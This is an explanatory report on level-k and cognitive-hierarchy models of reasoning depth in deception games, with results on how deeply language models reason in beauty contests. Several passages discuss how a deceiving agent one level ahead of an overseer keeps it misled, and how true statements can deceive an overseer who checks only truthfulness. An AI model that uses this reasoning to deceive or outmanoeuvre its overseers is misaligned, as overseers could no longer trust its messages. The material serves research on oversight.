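# Depth of strategic reasoning in language models playing deception games

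## How game theorists measure depth of reasoning

In most games, a player's best choice depends on what the other players will choose, and their choices depend on what they expect others to do. Behavioural game theorists, who study how people actually play games in experiments, count how many times a player works out a best reply to an opponent's predicted choice before acting. They call this number the player's depth of reasoning, or level. Researchers now also measure it in large language models, including in games where one player gains by deceiving another.

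Measuring depth of reasoning is useful for answering two questions. The first is whether a language model has a fixed depth, meaning that it takes the same number of reasoning steps whenever it lies or judges whether someone else is lying. The second is whether an agent can exploit an overseer that reasons one step less than it does. An overseer here is a person or program that must judge from messages or behaviour whether another agent is deceiving it. The unit of depth, a step of reasoning, comes from experiments in which people guessed numbers, with no deception involved.

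### The beauty contest

In a game economists call the beauty contest, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers won by picking the faces that other readers would pick.

A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what a player believes the others will do. Suppose players guess numbers from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who thinks the others choose at random expects an average of 50, so the best response is 33.3. A player who expects everyone else to guess 33.3 guesses 22.2, and one who expects everyone else to guess 22.2 guesses 14.8. Repeating this reasoning gives 9.9, then 6.6, and eventually approaches 0. The game's only equilibrium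 is for everyone to guess 0. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone.

The level-k model uses this chain to describe how people reason. It starts from a level-0 player, who does not reason about others and whose guess averages 50. A level-k player best-responds to the belief that everyone else is at level k−1, and so guesses 50 × (2/3)^k (ignoring the small effect of the player's own guess on the average). Crawford (2024) points out in *Strategic Thinking* that level 0 may not describe any real player and may exist only as the starting point for other players' reasoning. The choice of starting point still matters, and it changes when players can send messages, because a natural first assumption is then that others are telling the truth.

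Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the experiment with groups of 15 to 18 students. The average guess in the first round of the two-thirds sessions was 36.73, and nobody chose zero. Almost half the guesses were close to the level-1 or level-2 number, few fell between the two, and at most a tenth corresponded to level 3 or higher.

The same groups played four rounds, and their guesses fell steadily. After round one, the players had seen the previous average, so 50 was no longer the sensible place to start. When Nagel counted steps from the previous round's average, the most common depth stayed at two throughout, so the falling guesses don't show that the players were reasoning more deeply. Any analysis of a multi-round game needs the same correction, whoever the players are.

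### From a guess to a depth

Run backwards, the level-k formula converts a mean guess m into a depth:

k = ln(m/50) / ln(2/3)

*K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) used this conversion to put human groups and a language model on one scale. Its human figures come from *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999), which pooled 17 beauty-contest experiments. These included contests in the *Financial Times*, the Spanish business daily *Expansión* and the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* that drew about 7,900 entries. The table shows the means and depths from *K-Level Reasoning* alongside the share of players that Nagel and colleagues assigned to each level.

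| Group | Mean guess | Depth | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory students | 35.13 | 0.87 | 34% | 38% | 18% | 10% | 0% |
| Classroom students | 26.84 | 1.53 | 31% | 20% | 27% | 9% | 14% |
| Take-home students | 25.20 | 1.68 | 23% | 22% | 12% | 36% | 7% |
| Newspaper readers | 23.08 | 1.91 | 27% | 11% | 23% | 12% | 27% |
| Internet newsgroup | 22.16 | 2.01 | 25% | 12% | 19% | 13% | 30% |
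| Game theorists | 17.15 | 2.63 | 11% | 17% | 10% | 8% | 55% |

The ranking looks sensible. Students with five minutes to answer come out lowest, and people who study games for a living come out highest.

A single depth figure can misrepresent the members of a group. The theorists' figure was 2.63, although fewer than a fifth of them were at level 2 or 3 and more than half were at or near equilibrium. The depth calculated from a mean guess is also not the same as the mean depth. If half a group guesses 50 (level 0) and half guesses 22.2 (level 2), the mean guess is 36.1, which converts to a depth of 0.80, while the mean depth is 1. A mean guess above 50 converts to a negative depth, which has no clear meaning. The conversion is therefore useful for rough comparisons between groups, but much weaker as a description of how any one member thinks.

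### A mixture of opponents

Level-k players hold an odd belief. A level-3 player is certain that everybody else is at exactly level 2. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, replaced that certainty with a mixture: a level-k player best-responds to a population spread over all the levels from 0 to k−1. The levels themselves follow a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

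where f(k) is the share of players at level k and τ (tau) is the average level. The formula implies that f(k)/f(k−1) = τ/k, so each further step is harder to find in the population than the one before. The authors think that plausible if working memory is what limits people. A level-k player gets the relative shares of the lower levels right and overlooks everyone at level k or above, so the belief about level h is f(h) divided by the sum of f(0) to f(k−1).

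With τ = 1.5, about 22 per cent of players are at level 0, 33 per cent at level 1, 25 per cent at level 2, 13 per cent at level 3 and 7 per cent at higher levels. In the beauty contest, a level-1 player still guesses 33.3. A level-2 player expects level-0 and level-1 opponents in the ratio 40 to 60, which gives an average of 40, and so guesses 26.7. Level-3 and level-4 players guess 23.9 and 22.8. The guesses cluster instead of falling to zero because higher-level players in this model know that most others reason at low levels. A guess of about 23 is nearly level 2 in one model and nearly level 4 in the other, so a reported level means little unless the model is named.

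Across 24 beauty-contest data sets, the median estimate of τ was 1.61. Camerer and colleagues found that values between 1 and 2 accounted for results in nearly 100 games, and they suggested 1.5 as a default for untested games. The popular version of this finding is that people think about one and a half steps ahead.

Crawford accepts that the level-k and cognitive-hierarchy models fit about equally well but prefers level-k. He argues that cognitive hierarchy requires players to estimate the average depth of everyone else reasonably well, even though it assumes they cannot see past level k. He also objects that a τ of 1.5 puts 22 per cent of the population at level 0, far more than less constrained methods find. Camerer and colleagues reply that deeper players have less accurate beliefs about the population under level-k but more accurate ones under cognitive hierarchy. The plain level-k recursion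 is usually more convenient for studying an overseer and a deceiver, because each faces one opponent rather than a population.

### Estimating levels from choices

Real guesses rarely fall exactly on 33.3 or 22.2, so researchers estimate levels by maximum likelihood. They write down what each level would choose and spread probability around each choice to allow for error. Any proposed mix of levels then gives a probability for every guess in the data. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole data set, and a computer searches for the mix that makes this likelihood largest.

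Nagel and colleagues modelled the guesses as four bell curves plus a flat scatter of random guesses. They fixed only the curve next to zero and estimated the centres of the other three from the data. Those centres were 33.45, 22.56 and 13.48, compared with theoretical values of 33.33, 22.22 and 14.81. This is good evidence that the steps are real and that the researchers did not simply read them into the data.

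The method is weak at measuring level 0. A single guess with zero predicted probability would make the whole product zero. Including a level-0 player who might choose anything conveniently prevents this, but level 0 then absorbs every guess that the other levels cannot explain. Crawford notes that when researchers give the higher levels ordinary error terms, the estimated share of level 0 usually drops to zero. The 34 per cent of laboratory students at level 0 are therefore better read as students whose guesses are unexplained than as students who did not think.

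One guess per person is weak evidence of how that person reasons. In 2006, Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford addressed this with a series of 16 two-person guessing games, which their subjects played with changing partners and no feedback. Each player had a target and a permitted range, and earned more the closer the guess came to the target times the partner's guess. Suppose a player has target 0.7 and range 300 to 500, and the partner has target 1.5 and range 100 to 900. A level-1 player assumes the partner's guess averages 500 and guesses 350. A level-2 player expects a level-1 partner to guess 600 and guesses 420. A level-3 player guesses 367.5, and the equilibrium guess is 500. Because targets and ranges varied from game to game, a subject's 16 guesses could help identify the rule that subject followed. Of 88 subjects, 43 matched one rule exactly in at least 7 games: 20 at level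 1, 12 at level 2, 3 at level 3 and 8 at equilibrium.

In the beauty contest, two different ways of reasoning lead to the same guess at every step. A player might reach 22.2 by best replying to a level-1 crowd, or by ruling out all guesses above 66.7 as pointless and replying to the middle of the remaining range. The two methods predict different guesses across the 16 games, and Crawford reports that the evidence strongly favours the first, the chain of best replies.

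### The 11–20 money request game

Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein designed a game in 2012 in which each step of reasoning takes almost no arithmetic. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels.

A player who doesn't think strategically (level 0) would naturally request 20. The best response to 20 is 19, which pays 39. The best response to 19 is 18, and so on, so a request of 17 can be read directly as level 3. The level 1 choice doesn't depend much on the starting point, because 19 is also the best response to an opponent who picks at random.

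Players do best by reasoning exactly one step further than their opponent, not by reasoning as deeply as possible. Against an opponent who asks for 19, a request of 18 earns 38, but a request of 17 earns only 17, less than the opponent gets. Nobody can undercut a request of 11, so the best response to it is to give up on the bonus and ask for 20, which returns the chain of reasoning to its start.

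No pair of fixed requests is stable, so the only equilibrium is a mixed strategy, in which players choose at random with set probabilities. They request 20 with a probability of 5 per cent, 19 with 10, 18 with 15, 17 with 20, and 16 and 15 with 25 each. Against an opponent who plays this way, each of those requests earns 20 on average, and even a player who knows the probabilities can't average more.

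### Three things "depth" can mean

A player who guesses 33 in the beauty contest is called "level 1", which can mean three things. One step of reasoning may be the most the player can manage. The guess may instead reflect how deeply the player expects opponents to reason, since anyone who expects random guesses should stop after one step, whatever their ability. Or "level 1" may describe only the guess, not the thinking behind it. Experimenters observe the guess and have to infer the player's ability and beliefs, but papers switch between the three meanings more often than they should.

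The comments sent in with the *Spektrum* entries show that a guess can understate how far a player is able to reason. Nagel and colleagues drew a random sample of 50 readers who had spelled out the whole chain of reasoning down to the equilibrium. Only 21 of them guessed between 0 and 1. The other 29 deliberately guessed higher, and ten of them guessed 10 or more, which the conversion formula scores as level 4 or less. They doubted that other readers would reason as far as they had, and they were right, since the winning numbers in the three contests were 13, 14.7 and 16.99.

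A player who reasons at a low level in one game may be capable of more, but correctly expect opponents to reason only a few steps ahead. In Nagel's two-thirds sessions, the best guess was about 25, close to level 2, so a student who guessed 22 was playing nearly as well as anyone could. People's levels also change between games and between opponents, as we would expect if those levels depend heavily on beliefs about how opponents will play.

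The measure can also overestimate a player's depth of reasoning. The *Financial Times* explained its rules with an example in which 20 was the winning number. A reader who copied that number would score a depth of 2.3 without having thought about the other players, and the average guess in that contest was the lowest of the three newspaper contests.

Depth of reasoning is even harder to infer from a player's choice when there are few actions to choose from. Crawford takes an example from M. M. Kaye's novel *The Far Pavilions*, whose hero, Ash, must flee north or south as winter approaches. His mentor tells him to ride north into the cold, because the pursuers will be sure he has gone south for the warmth. Crawford reads this as level 3. An Ash who simply likes warmth is level 1, pursuers who anticipate him are level 2, and the mentor's advice is a response to those pursuers. But with the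 payoffs that Crawford assigns, a level-2 Ash also rides north, and an Ash playing the equilibrium mixed strategy does so three times in four. Only the mentor's explanation shows which reasoning led to the choice. Deciding whether to lie or whether to believe someone is also a choice between two actions, so a single such decision is very weak evidence of depth.

### Numbering

Not all authors start counting levels of reasoning at the same point. In this report, a level-0 player doesn't model any other player, and each best reply to a modelled opponent adds one level.

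Two other labels are common in simulation work. A k-ToM opponent (ToM stands for theory of mind) is a simulated player that learns from play and models its opponent's learning to order k. The simplest, 0-ToM, tracks how often the opponent has made each choice and plays the best reply to its forecast, so it corresponds to level 1. Depth of mentalising, or DoM, describes how deeply an agent's models of other agents are nested, and starts at −1 for an agent with no such model. Zhang and colleagues number from 1, so their K = 1, at which a language model responds to the situation without anticipating anyone, corresponds to level 0. Their first-round measurements are consistent with this, as GPT-4 showed a depth of 1.18 when prompted at K = 2 and 1.89 at K = 3.

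| Level | k-ToM | DoM | K in Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (random or fixed player) | DoM(−1) | K = 1 |
| 1 | 0-ToM | DoM(0) | K = 2 |
| 2 | 1-ToM | DoM(1) | K = 3 |
| 3 | 2-ToM | DoM(2) | K = 4 |

The level-k scale matches the k-ToM scale only loosely, because k-ToM players revise their forecasts after every round and a textbook level-k player never does. The match is still close enough to convert between the two scales, which prevents the most common confusion. A 1-ToM deceiver facing a 0-ToM overseer, for example, is a level-2 player facing a level-1 player, so the deceiver is one level higher on both scales.

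## What level-k theory says about lying and believing

Economists call a message cheap talk when it doesn't bind the sender and affects payoffs only by changing what the receiver does. Standard game theory predicts that cheap talk will never deceive an opponent, yet people often deceive opponents with it. Level-k reasoning offers an explanation and makes definite predictions about what happens when a liar and a listener reason to different depths.

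### Why costless lies should fail

Suppose a sender and a receiver play a game in which whatever one gains, the other loses. If the sender's message carried any information, the receiver would use it and gain, so the sender would do better with a message that carried none. In every equilibrium, the message is therefore uninformative and the receiver ignores it. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium.

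A sender and receiver whose interests partly conflict can still communicate to some extent. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017) describes the standard model, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. The sender knows a number and wants the receiver to estimate it somewhat too high. Full honesty can't be an equilibrium, because a sender whose reports were always believed would start to exaggerate. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which range the number falls in. The ranges get coarser as the conflict grows, until the sender's messages carry no information, which is called babbling.

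Messages in these equilibria are vague, but they don't systematically mislead anyone, because the receiver knows how to interpret them. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, objects that real liars do mislead people. Liars also tend to lie in the direction that would benefit them if the listener believed them, which is odd if listeners never believe them.

### Crawford's account of D-Day

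*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) starts from the Allied landings of 1944. The Allies could attack at Calais or in Normandy, and Calais was the more valuable target. Before attacking, they placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest that they would land at Calais. The Germans put too much of their defence at Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. Crawford treats the fake army as a nearly costless message, and admits that the history was much more complex.

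We need to explain why the Germans acted on a signal that an enemy could easily fake, and why the Allies, if they expected the trick to work, didn't feint at Normandy and take Calais instead.

Crawford's model has two kinds of player on each side. The boundedly rational ones are level-k players, whose reasoning starts from a truthful sender or a trusting receiver. Crawford justifies this starting point by arguing that people who hear a message, even from an enemy, first work out its literal meaning and only then consider the sender's motives. Level-1 Allies expect the Germans to believe them, so they announce Normandy and attack Calais. Level-2 Allies expect disbelief, so they announce Calais and attack Calais. Both attack Calais, the bigger prize, because they are certain how the Germans will read the message. The level-k Germans either believe the message or assume the opposite.

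The other players are sophisticated. They know how common each kind of player is, and they choose best responses to the whole mixture, including to each other.

The outcome depends on how many players are sophisticated. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the Allies gain 1.5 from attacking an undefended Calais, 1 from attacking an undefended Normandy, and nothing from attacking a defended place. The Germans lose whatever the Allies gain. On each side, 30 per cent of players are sophisticated. The other Allies are level-k liars (40 per cent) and level-k truth-tellers (30 per cent). The other Germans either believe messages (40 per cent) or invert them (30 per cent).

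Sophisticated Germans then defend Calais whatever they hear. An announcement of Normandy can only come from a level-k liar who is about to attack Calais. An announcement of Calais comes equally often from truth-tellers, who will attack Calais, and from sophisticated Allies, who will attack Normandy, so the Germans defend Calais because losing it would be worse. Sophisticated Allies announce Calais and attack Normandy, which beats both the believers and the sophisticated Germans and earns 0.7 on average. Announcing Normandy and attacking Calais would beat only the believers and earn 0.6.

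So a sophisticated German loses to a sophisticated Ally without being fooled, accepting a small loss to avoid a larger one. Sophisticated Germans lose 0.3 on average and believers lose 0.9. If no messages were possible and everyone played the equilibrium, each German would lose 0.6.

Crawford concludes that, for plausible parameter values, sophisticated senders do not try for the better prize. In the example, this holds only if enough Germans are sophisticated to make the safer plan worthwhile. If only 10 per cent were sophisticated and half were believers, feinting at Normandy would earn 0.75 and feinting at Calais 0.6.

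When most players are sophisticated, the equilibrium is in mixed strategies and gives the same result as the game without communication. Suppose sophisticated players make up 70 per cent of each side. The other 30 per cent of Allies, who are level-k, all attack Calais. Sophisticated Allies attack Calais one time in seven, which brings the total to 40 per cent, and they choose their messages so that neither message gives any clue to the target. Germans therefore lose 0.6 on average wherever they defend, so even those who believe the message lose no more than if the Allies had sent none. Sophisticated Germans also randomise, and they protect the level-k Germans from a sender who might otherwise exploit them.

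### Lying about a coin

A smaller game isolates the effect of depth. The sender sees how a coin landed and says "heads" or "tails". The receiver then guesses how it landed and wins if the guess is right. Otherwise, the sender wins.

A level-0 sender tells the truth and a level-0 receiver believes it. By the usual convention in message games, a level-k sender best-responds to a level-(k−1) receiver, and a level-k receiver best-responds to a level-k sender. A level-1 sender therefore lies to the trusting receiver, and a level-1 receiver disbelieves the lie. A level-2 sender expects disbelief and tells the truth, so a level-2 receiver believes. This pattern repeats, so senders tell the truth and receivers believe the message at even levels, while senders lie and receivers disbelieve at odd levels. The table shows who wins.

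| | Receiver 0 (believes) | Receiver 1 (disbelieves) | Receiver 2 (believes) | Receiver 3 (disbelieves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender 0 (truth) | Receiver | Sender | Receiver | Sender |
| Sender 1 (lie) | Sender | Receiver | Sender | Receiver |
| Sender 2 (truth) | Receiver | Sender | Receiver | Sender |
| Sender 3 (lie) | Sender | Receiver | Sender | Receiver |

A sender always wins if it is exactly one level above or below the receiver, and always loses if it is two levels above. For example, a level-3 sender lies because it expects a level-2 receiver, who would believe the lie. A level-1 receiver disbelieves it and guesses correctly. Reasoning further than the opponent doesn't help here unless the sender knows how far the opponent reasons.

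Watching more rounds doesn't reveal a player's exact level either, because level 1 and level 3 behave identically. An experiment with people or language models that records only whether a message was true can at best distinguish odd levels from even ones.

The receiver can protect itself without estimating the sender's depth by believing the message half the time, at random. If the receiver believes the message with probability q, a sender who always lies wins with probability q, and one who always tells the truth wins with probability 1 − q. The larger of these probabilities is smallest when q is one half, and both are then one half. A receiver who guesses at random therefore loses half the time against any sender, however deeply the sender reasons. But random guessing also ignores the information in honest messages. Against senders who tell the truth nine times in ten, a receiver who always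 believes would be right 90 per cent of the time, and one who guesses at random only 50 per cent.

### Lying about a quantity

Suppose the sender now reports a number. The true quantity is 5. The receiver wants an accurate estimate, but the sender wants the estimate to be 7, which is 2 too high. The receiver knows about this bias.

Suppose the true value is 5 and the sender's bias is 2. A level-0 sender reports 5, and a level-0 receiver takes reports at face value. A level-1 sender adds 2 and reports 7, so a level-1 receiver subtracts 2. A level-2 sender expects that subtraction and reports 9, so a level-2 receiver subtracts 4. In Crawford's notation, for a true value S and a bias b, the level-k sender's message is M = S + kb and the level-k receiver's estimate is M − kb. The receiver's error is therefore b times the difference between the sender's level and the receiver's.

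| Sender's level minus receiver's | Receiver's estimate | Receiver's error | Sender's distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

When the sender is one level ahead, the receiver's error is 2, whether the levels are 1 and 0 or 11 and 10. So an overseer doesn't become safer by reasoning more deeply if the sender stays one level ahead. A larger gap increases the receiver's error but doesn't help the sender, who overshoots the target. A sender two levels ahead ends up as far from the target as if the receiver knew the truth.

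Unlike the coin game, this game can reveal a sender's level. If the bias is 2, an observer who knows the bias and the true number can divide the exaggeration by 2 to get the level. This works only when the scale extends far enough to fit the full exaggeration. On a scale from 1 to 5, for example, a sender whose true number is 3 reports 5 at level 1 and can't report a higher number at level 2.

### What people do when lying is free

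In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, Cai and Wang (2006) tested the 1982 theory in the laboratory. Each sender learned one of five possible numbers and sent a message of the form "The number I received is X" to a receiver whose interests differed by a known amount. Senders revealed more than even the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on the messages more than they should have, a pattern economists call overcommunication. Yet average payoffs for both sides were very close to the equilibrium prediction.

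Kawagoe and Takizawa (2009), in *Equilibrium refinement vs. level-k analysis*, used simpler games with two kinds of sender. In the most revealing game, which they had already described in the working paper *Why Lying Pays* (2005), the sender is type A or type B with equal probability and says "I am type A" or "I am type B". The receiver then picks X, which is best against type A; Y, which is best against type B; or the safe option Z. Each cell lists the sender's payoff, then the receiver's.

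| Sender's true type | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |
| B | 3, 1 | 2, 4 | 4, 3 |

Type A wants the receiver to identify it correctly, and type B wants to pass as type A. In equilibrium, the messages carry no information and the receiver always picks Z. Two groups of 13 subjects each played 13 rounds in 1999, with changing roles and partners, for a total of 156 plays. Type B senders lied in 54 of 78 plays. Receivers chose Z in only half of the plays, with no sign of convergence over the rounds. About a third of the receivers who heard "I am type A" believed it and picked X.

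Only 54 per cent of the "I am type A" messages were true, so trusting them and picking X had an expected payoff of about 2.6, while picking Z guaranteed 3. Level-k reasoning accounts for both responses, because a level-0 receiver picks X and a level-1 receiver, who expects type B to lie, picks Z. Kawagoe and Takizawa found that level-k analysis explained their data better than the rules theorists have proposed for choosing among equilibria.

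The individual records fit level-k theory less well, because many subjects chose X in some rounds and Z in others. Kawagoe and Takizawa also found that four of the 13 subjects in the second group usually hid their type as senders but tended to believe others as receivers. If each person had a fixed level, someone who had worked out that lying benefits the sender should also have expected others to lie.

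### Watching senders' eyes

In *Pinocchio's Pupil*, Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010) tried to observe senders' reasoning directly. The sender saw a true number and sent the receiver a number, and the receiver then chose a number, all from 1 to 5. Receivers earned most by matching the true number, and senders earned most when the receiver's choice was b above it, with b equal to 0, 1 or 2. In the main experiment, 36 Caltech students played 45 rounds with changing partners, while a camera recorded where some of the senders looked and how wide their pupils were.

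With no conflict of interest, senders nearly always told the truth and receivers believed them. With a bias of 2, equilibrium theory predicts babbling, and so no correlation between the true number and the receiver's choice, but the actual correlation was 0.32. With a bias of 1, it was 0.49, below the 0.65 of the most informative equilibrium, so by this measure people overcommunicated only when the conflict was large. Receivers still gained nothing from listening at a bias of 2. They earned an average of 80.55 points, and would have earned 80.80 by ignoring every message and always choosing 3, the middle of the range.

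Wang and colleagues sorted 17 senders by the rule that best fitted their messages. One was truthful, four were at level 1, three at level 2 and four at equilibrium, which on this short scale is the same as level 3. Another four best-responded to what receivers actually did, and one fitted no rule. (The text of the 2009 manuscript puts 18 per cent of subjects at level 0, which doesn't match this count.)

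The gaze data partly support the idea that senders reason through the levels one at a time. A level-2 sender who knows the number is 2 and has a bias of 2 should check what happens if the receiver chooses 2, then 4, then 5. Of the six eye-tracked senders at level 1 or 2, five had gaze patterns that best matched the level their messages implied. But the margins were small, and the screen didn't display the bias, so every sender had to compare some of the same payoffs to work it out.

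Senders also spent about five times as long on the payoffs for the true number as on those for any other number. A receiver doesn't know the true number and has to weigh all five possible numbers, so these senders were not fully considering the game from the receiver's position.

This habit made the true number easier to predict. At a bias of 2, a statistical forecast that combined messages with gaze got the number wrong 38 per cent of the time, while the real receivers got it wrong 78 per cent of the time. Someone who can observe part of a sender's reasoning may not need to reason as deeply as the sender. But the senders didn't know that anyone would use their gaze this way, and Wang and colleagues expect that they would look elsewhere if they did.

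*Cheap Talk Games*, a later replication, had each of its Taiwanese subjects play both this game and a simpler version with only three possible numbers. It again found overcommunication, but play was closer to equilibrium in the simpler version. A person's measured level therefore depends partly on how hard the game is.

### Deceiving by telling the truth

In the coin game, a level-2 sender wins by telling the truth to someone who expects a lie. Crawford illustrates this with a story from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee by an easy main road or by the difficult Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, waits in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao assumes the fires are a bluff and takes the Huarong Road into the ambush.

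Kongming's message was deceptive but not a lie, because it was true. By the convention used for the coin, Kongming is a level-2 sender and Cao Cao a level-1 receiver. Crawford adds a level at every reply, whichever side makes it, which makes Kongming level 3 and Cao Cao level 2, still one level apart.

Matthias Sutter tested for this kind of deception in a 2009 sender-receiver experiment, in which he also asked senders what they expected the receiver to do. He counted a true message as deceptive if its sender expected the receiver not to follow it, and he found many such messages. A count of false statements therefore underestimates how often people try to deceive, and an overseer who checks only whether statements are true would miss these cases. To identify them, an experimenter has to know what the sender believed about the receiver.

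### Do people simply dislike lying?

A simpler possible explanation for overcommunication is that people find lying unpleasant, and so tell the truth more often than a purely selfish player would. Several experiments support this. For example, Uri Gneezy found in 2005 that people lie less when the lie costs the other person more.

Lying aversion and level-k reasoning are hard to tell apart because both predict messages that exaggerate but still carry information. Under lying aversion, the honesty comes from the sender's preferences, while in a level-k model it comes from the truthful starting point. As Lafky, Lai and Lim explain, a few rounds of best responses remove only some of that initial honesty.

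The receivers' behaviour favours level-k. If senders were honest out of conscience and receivers understood this, receivers would trust them exactly as much as the senders' behaviour warranted. Crawford notes that receivers in the eye-tracking experiment trusted senders too much and chose higher numbers than were best given what senders did.

Wang and colleagues also looked for signs of guilt. Just after senders chose a message, their pupils were about 2 per cent wider for each point of exaggeration, which could indicate either guilt or mental effort. At a bias of 2, senders who looked more at the receiver's payoffs exaggerated more, by 0.88 on average against 0.71 for the rest. This is the opposite of what we would expect if guilt about the receiver's losses held senders back, but the gaze data come from only ten senders, so the result is suggestive at most.

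*Preferences vs. strategic thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) provides the most direct test. Teams made decisions both in a strategic communication game and in a setting with no strategic element, where only a preference for honesty could affect their decisions. The great majority of truthful messages in the strategic game were also best responses to what the senders believed about the receivers. A dislike of lying is therefore not needed to explain most of the honesty in these experiments, although some people surely do dislike lying.

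Models of iterated reasoning such as level-k only partly explain the exaggeration in Minozzi and Woon (2016), where two senders with private biases competed to influence one receiver. The senders exaggerated consistently, and more so over time. They seemed to know that they had to exaggerate, but adjusted too little to their own information and to what their opponents had done. A sender who adds 2 to every number out of habit sends the same messages as a level-1 sender with a bias of 2, but hasn't worked out a best response to anyone.

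## The view that each model has a level of its own

If each language model reasoned at a fixed depth, overseeing it would be fairly easy. An evaluator could measure the model's level once, and the overseer could correct for it from then on. For example, in the game where a sender exaggerates a quantity, a receiver who knows the sender is at level 2 can subtract twice the bias to get the true number.

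Teo (2026) proposes a version of this view in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. On Teo's account, training ties a level to each type of game, and a model retrieves that level when it plays a game of that type. A model is "static" if it keeps one level through all the rounds of a game, whatever the other players do. Its level is "retrieved by category" if the model bases it on the kind of game, such as a guessing contest, rather than working it out from the particular rules and the current round.

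It is reasonable to expect each model to have its own level of strategic reasoning. A model's weights don't change while it plays, and every copy has the same weights, so the copies might well share a habit that a crowd of different people would not.

### GPT-4 under different prompts

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues measured GPT-4's depth in a beauty contest where the target was 0.8 times the average, so their formula uses 0.8 instead of two-thirds. When they asked only for a number, its first-round depth was 0.25, equivalent to a guess of about 47. The laboratory students they compared it with had a depth of 0.87. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its depth to 1.25, and asking it to act as an expert on games raised it to 0.89.

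Zhang and colleagues then tried recursive prompting. A program prompts the model to predict each opponent's choice in a separate session, then gives the model these predictions and prompts it for the best reply. They call this K = 2, which is level 1. For K = 3, the program adds a layer, so that the model first predicts what each opponent expects the others to do. With this prompt, GPT-4 reached 1.89, close to the 1.91 that newspaper readers reached.

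The extra layer helped only against some opponents. Against four copies of GPT-4 with the plain prompt, the K = 2 player won 82 per cent of rounds and the K = 3 player 77 per cent. Against four K = 2 opponents, the K = 2 player won 52 per cent and the K = 3 player 60 per cent. Each figure comes from only about 100 rounds, so the differences could easily be noise, but they fit the general rule that the best depth is one step deeper than the opponent's.

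A single model therefore scored from 0.25 to 1.89 depending on the prompt. Someone who thinks training fixes a model's level can attribute the 1.89 mostly to the program, which decides how many predictions to nest while the model answers one simple question at a time. The 1.25 from step-by-step prompting is harder to explain this way, because the prompt doesn't specify how many steps to take.

Lu (2025), in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, also found shallow play. Several types of model played the beauty contest at levels between 0 and 1, lower than people in earlier experiments. Based on these early figures, it would have been fair to say that language models in general play at about level 1 at most.

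### Higher scores from newer models

Later studies found much deeper play. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave five chat models from 2024 the rules of 16 published beauty-contest experiments and collected 50 answers from each model for each experiment. In Nagel's two-thirds game, where students had averaged 36.73, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 17.76 and GPT-4o mini 17.98, both equivalent to a depth of about 2.5. GPT-4o averaged 21.16 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 9.82. Only Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, averaged close to the students, at 35.68.

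Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, compared three standard models with three reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Each model played an 11-player beauty contest 100 separate times. Kader and Lee then changed the rules one at a time. They also used Costa-Gomes and Crawford's 16 guessing games and the 11–20 money request game. The table gives their estimates of τ, the average number of steps in the cognitive hierarchy model. The first four columns are beauty contests, and the last three models are the reasoning models.

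| Model | Target 2/3 | Target 1/2 | Target 4/3 | Two players | 16 guessing games | 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.87 | – | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | 0.00 |
| o1-preview | 4.42 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 7.09 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.00 | 2.83 | 0.00 | 2.33 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
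| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 2.12 | 0.00 | 1.86 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| Humans | 0.00 | 1.08 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash have no figure for the guessing games because they nearly always failed the preliminary questions about best responses. In the beauty contest and the 11–20 game, every model could work out the best response once Kader and Lee told it what the others had chosen, but the weaker models had trouble predicting those choices.

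The ranking is good evidence that models differ in ways that carry over from one game to the next. Among the models, OpenAI's o1-preview comes first in five of the six columns and second in the other, and Gemini 1.5 Flash comes last or joint last wherever it played.

A model's estimated level does not stay the same from one game to another. The estimate for o1-preview ranges from 0.95 to 7.09. Part of that range arises because the lower number always wins in a two-player contest. A model that notices this can guess 0 without reasoning through a chain of replies, and o1-preview nearly always guessed 0.

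With a target of four-thirds, the chain of best replies goes up instead of down, from 66.7 to 88.9 to 100. A player who worked out each reply would find this no harder than the usual game, yet every model except o1-preview scored zero. Kader and Lee suspect that training text mostly covers contests in which the guesses go down. A model that retrieves a level for "beauty contest" might fail in this way, but so might one that has only memorised the usual answers.

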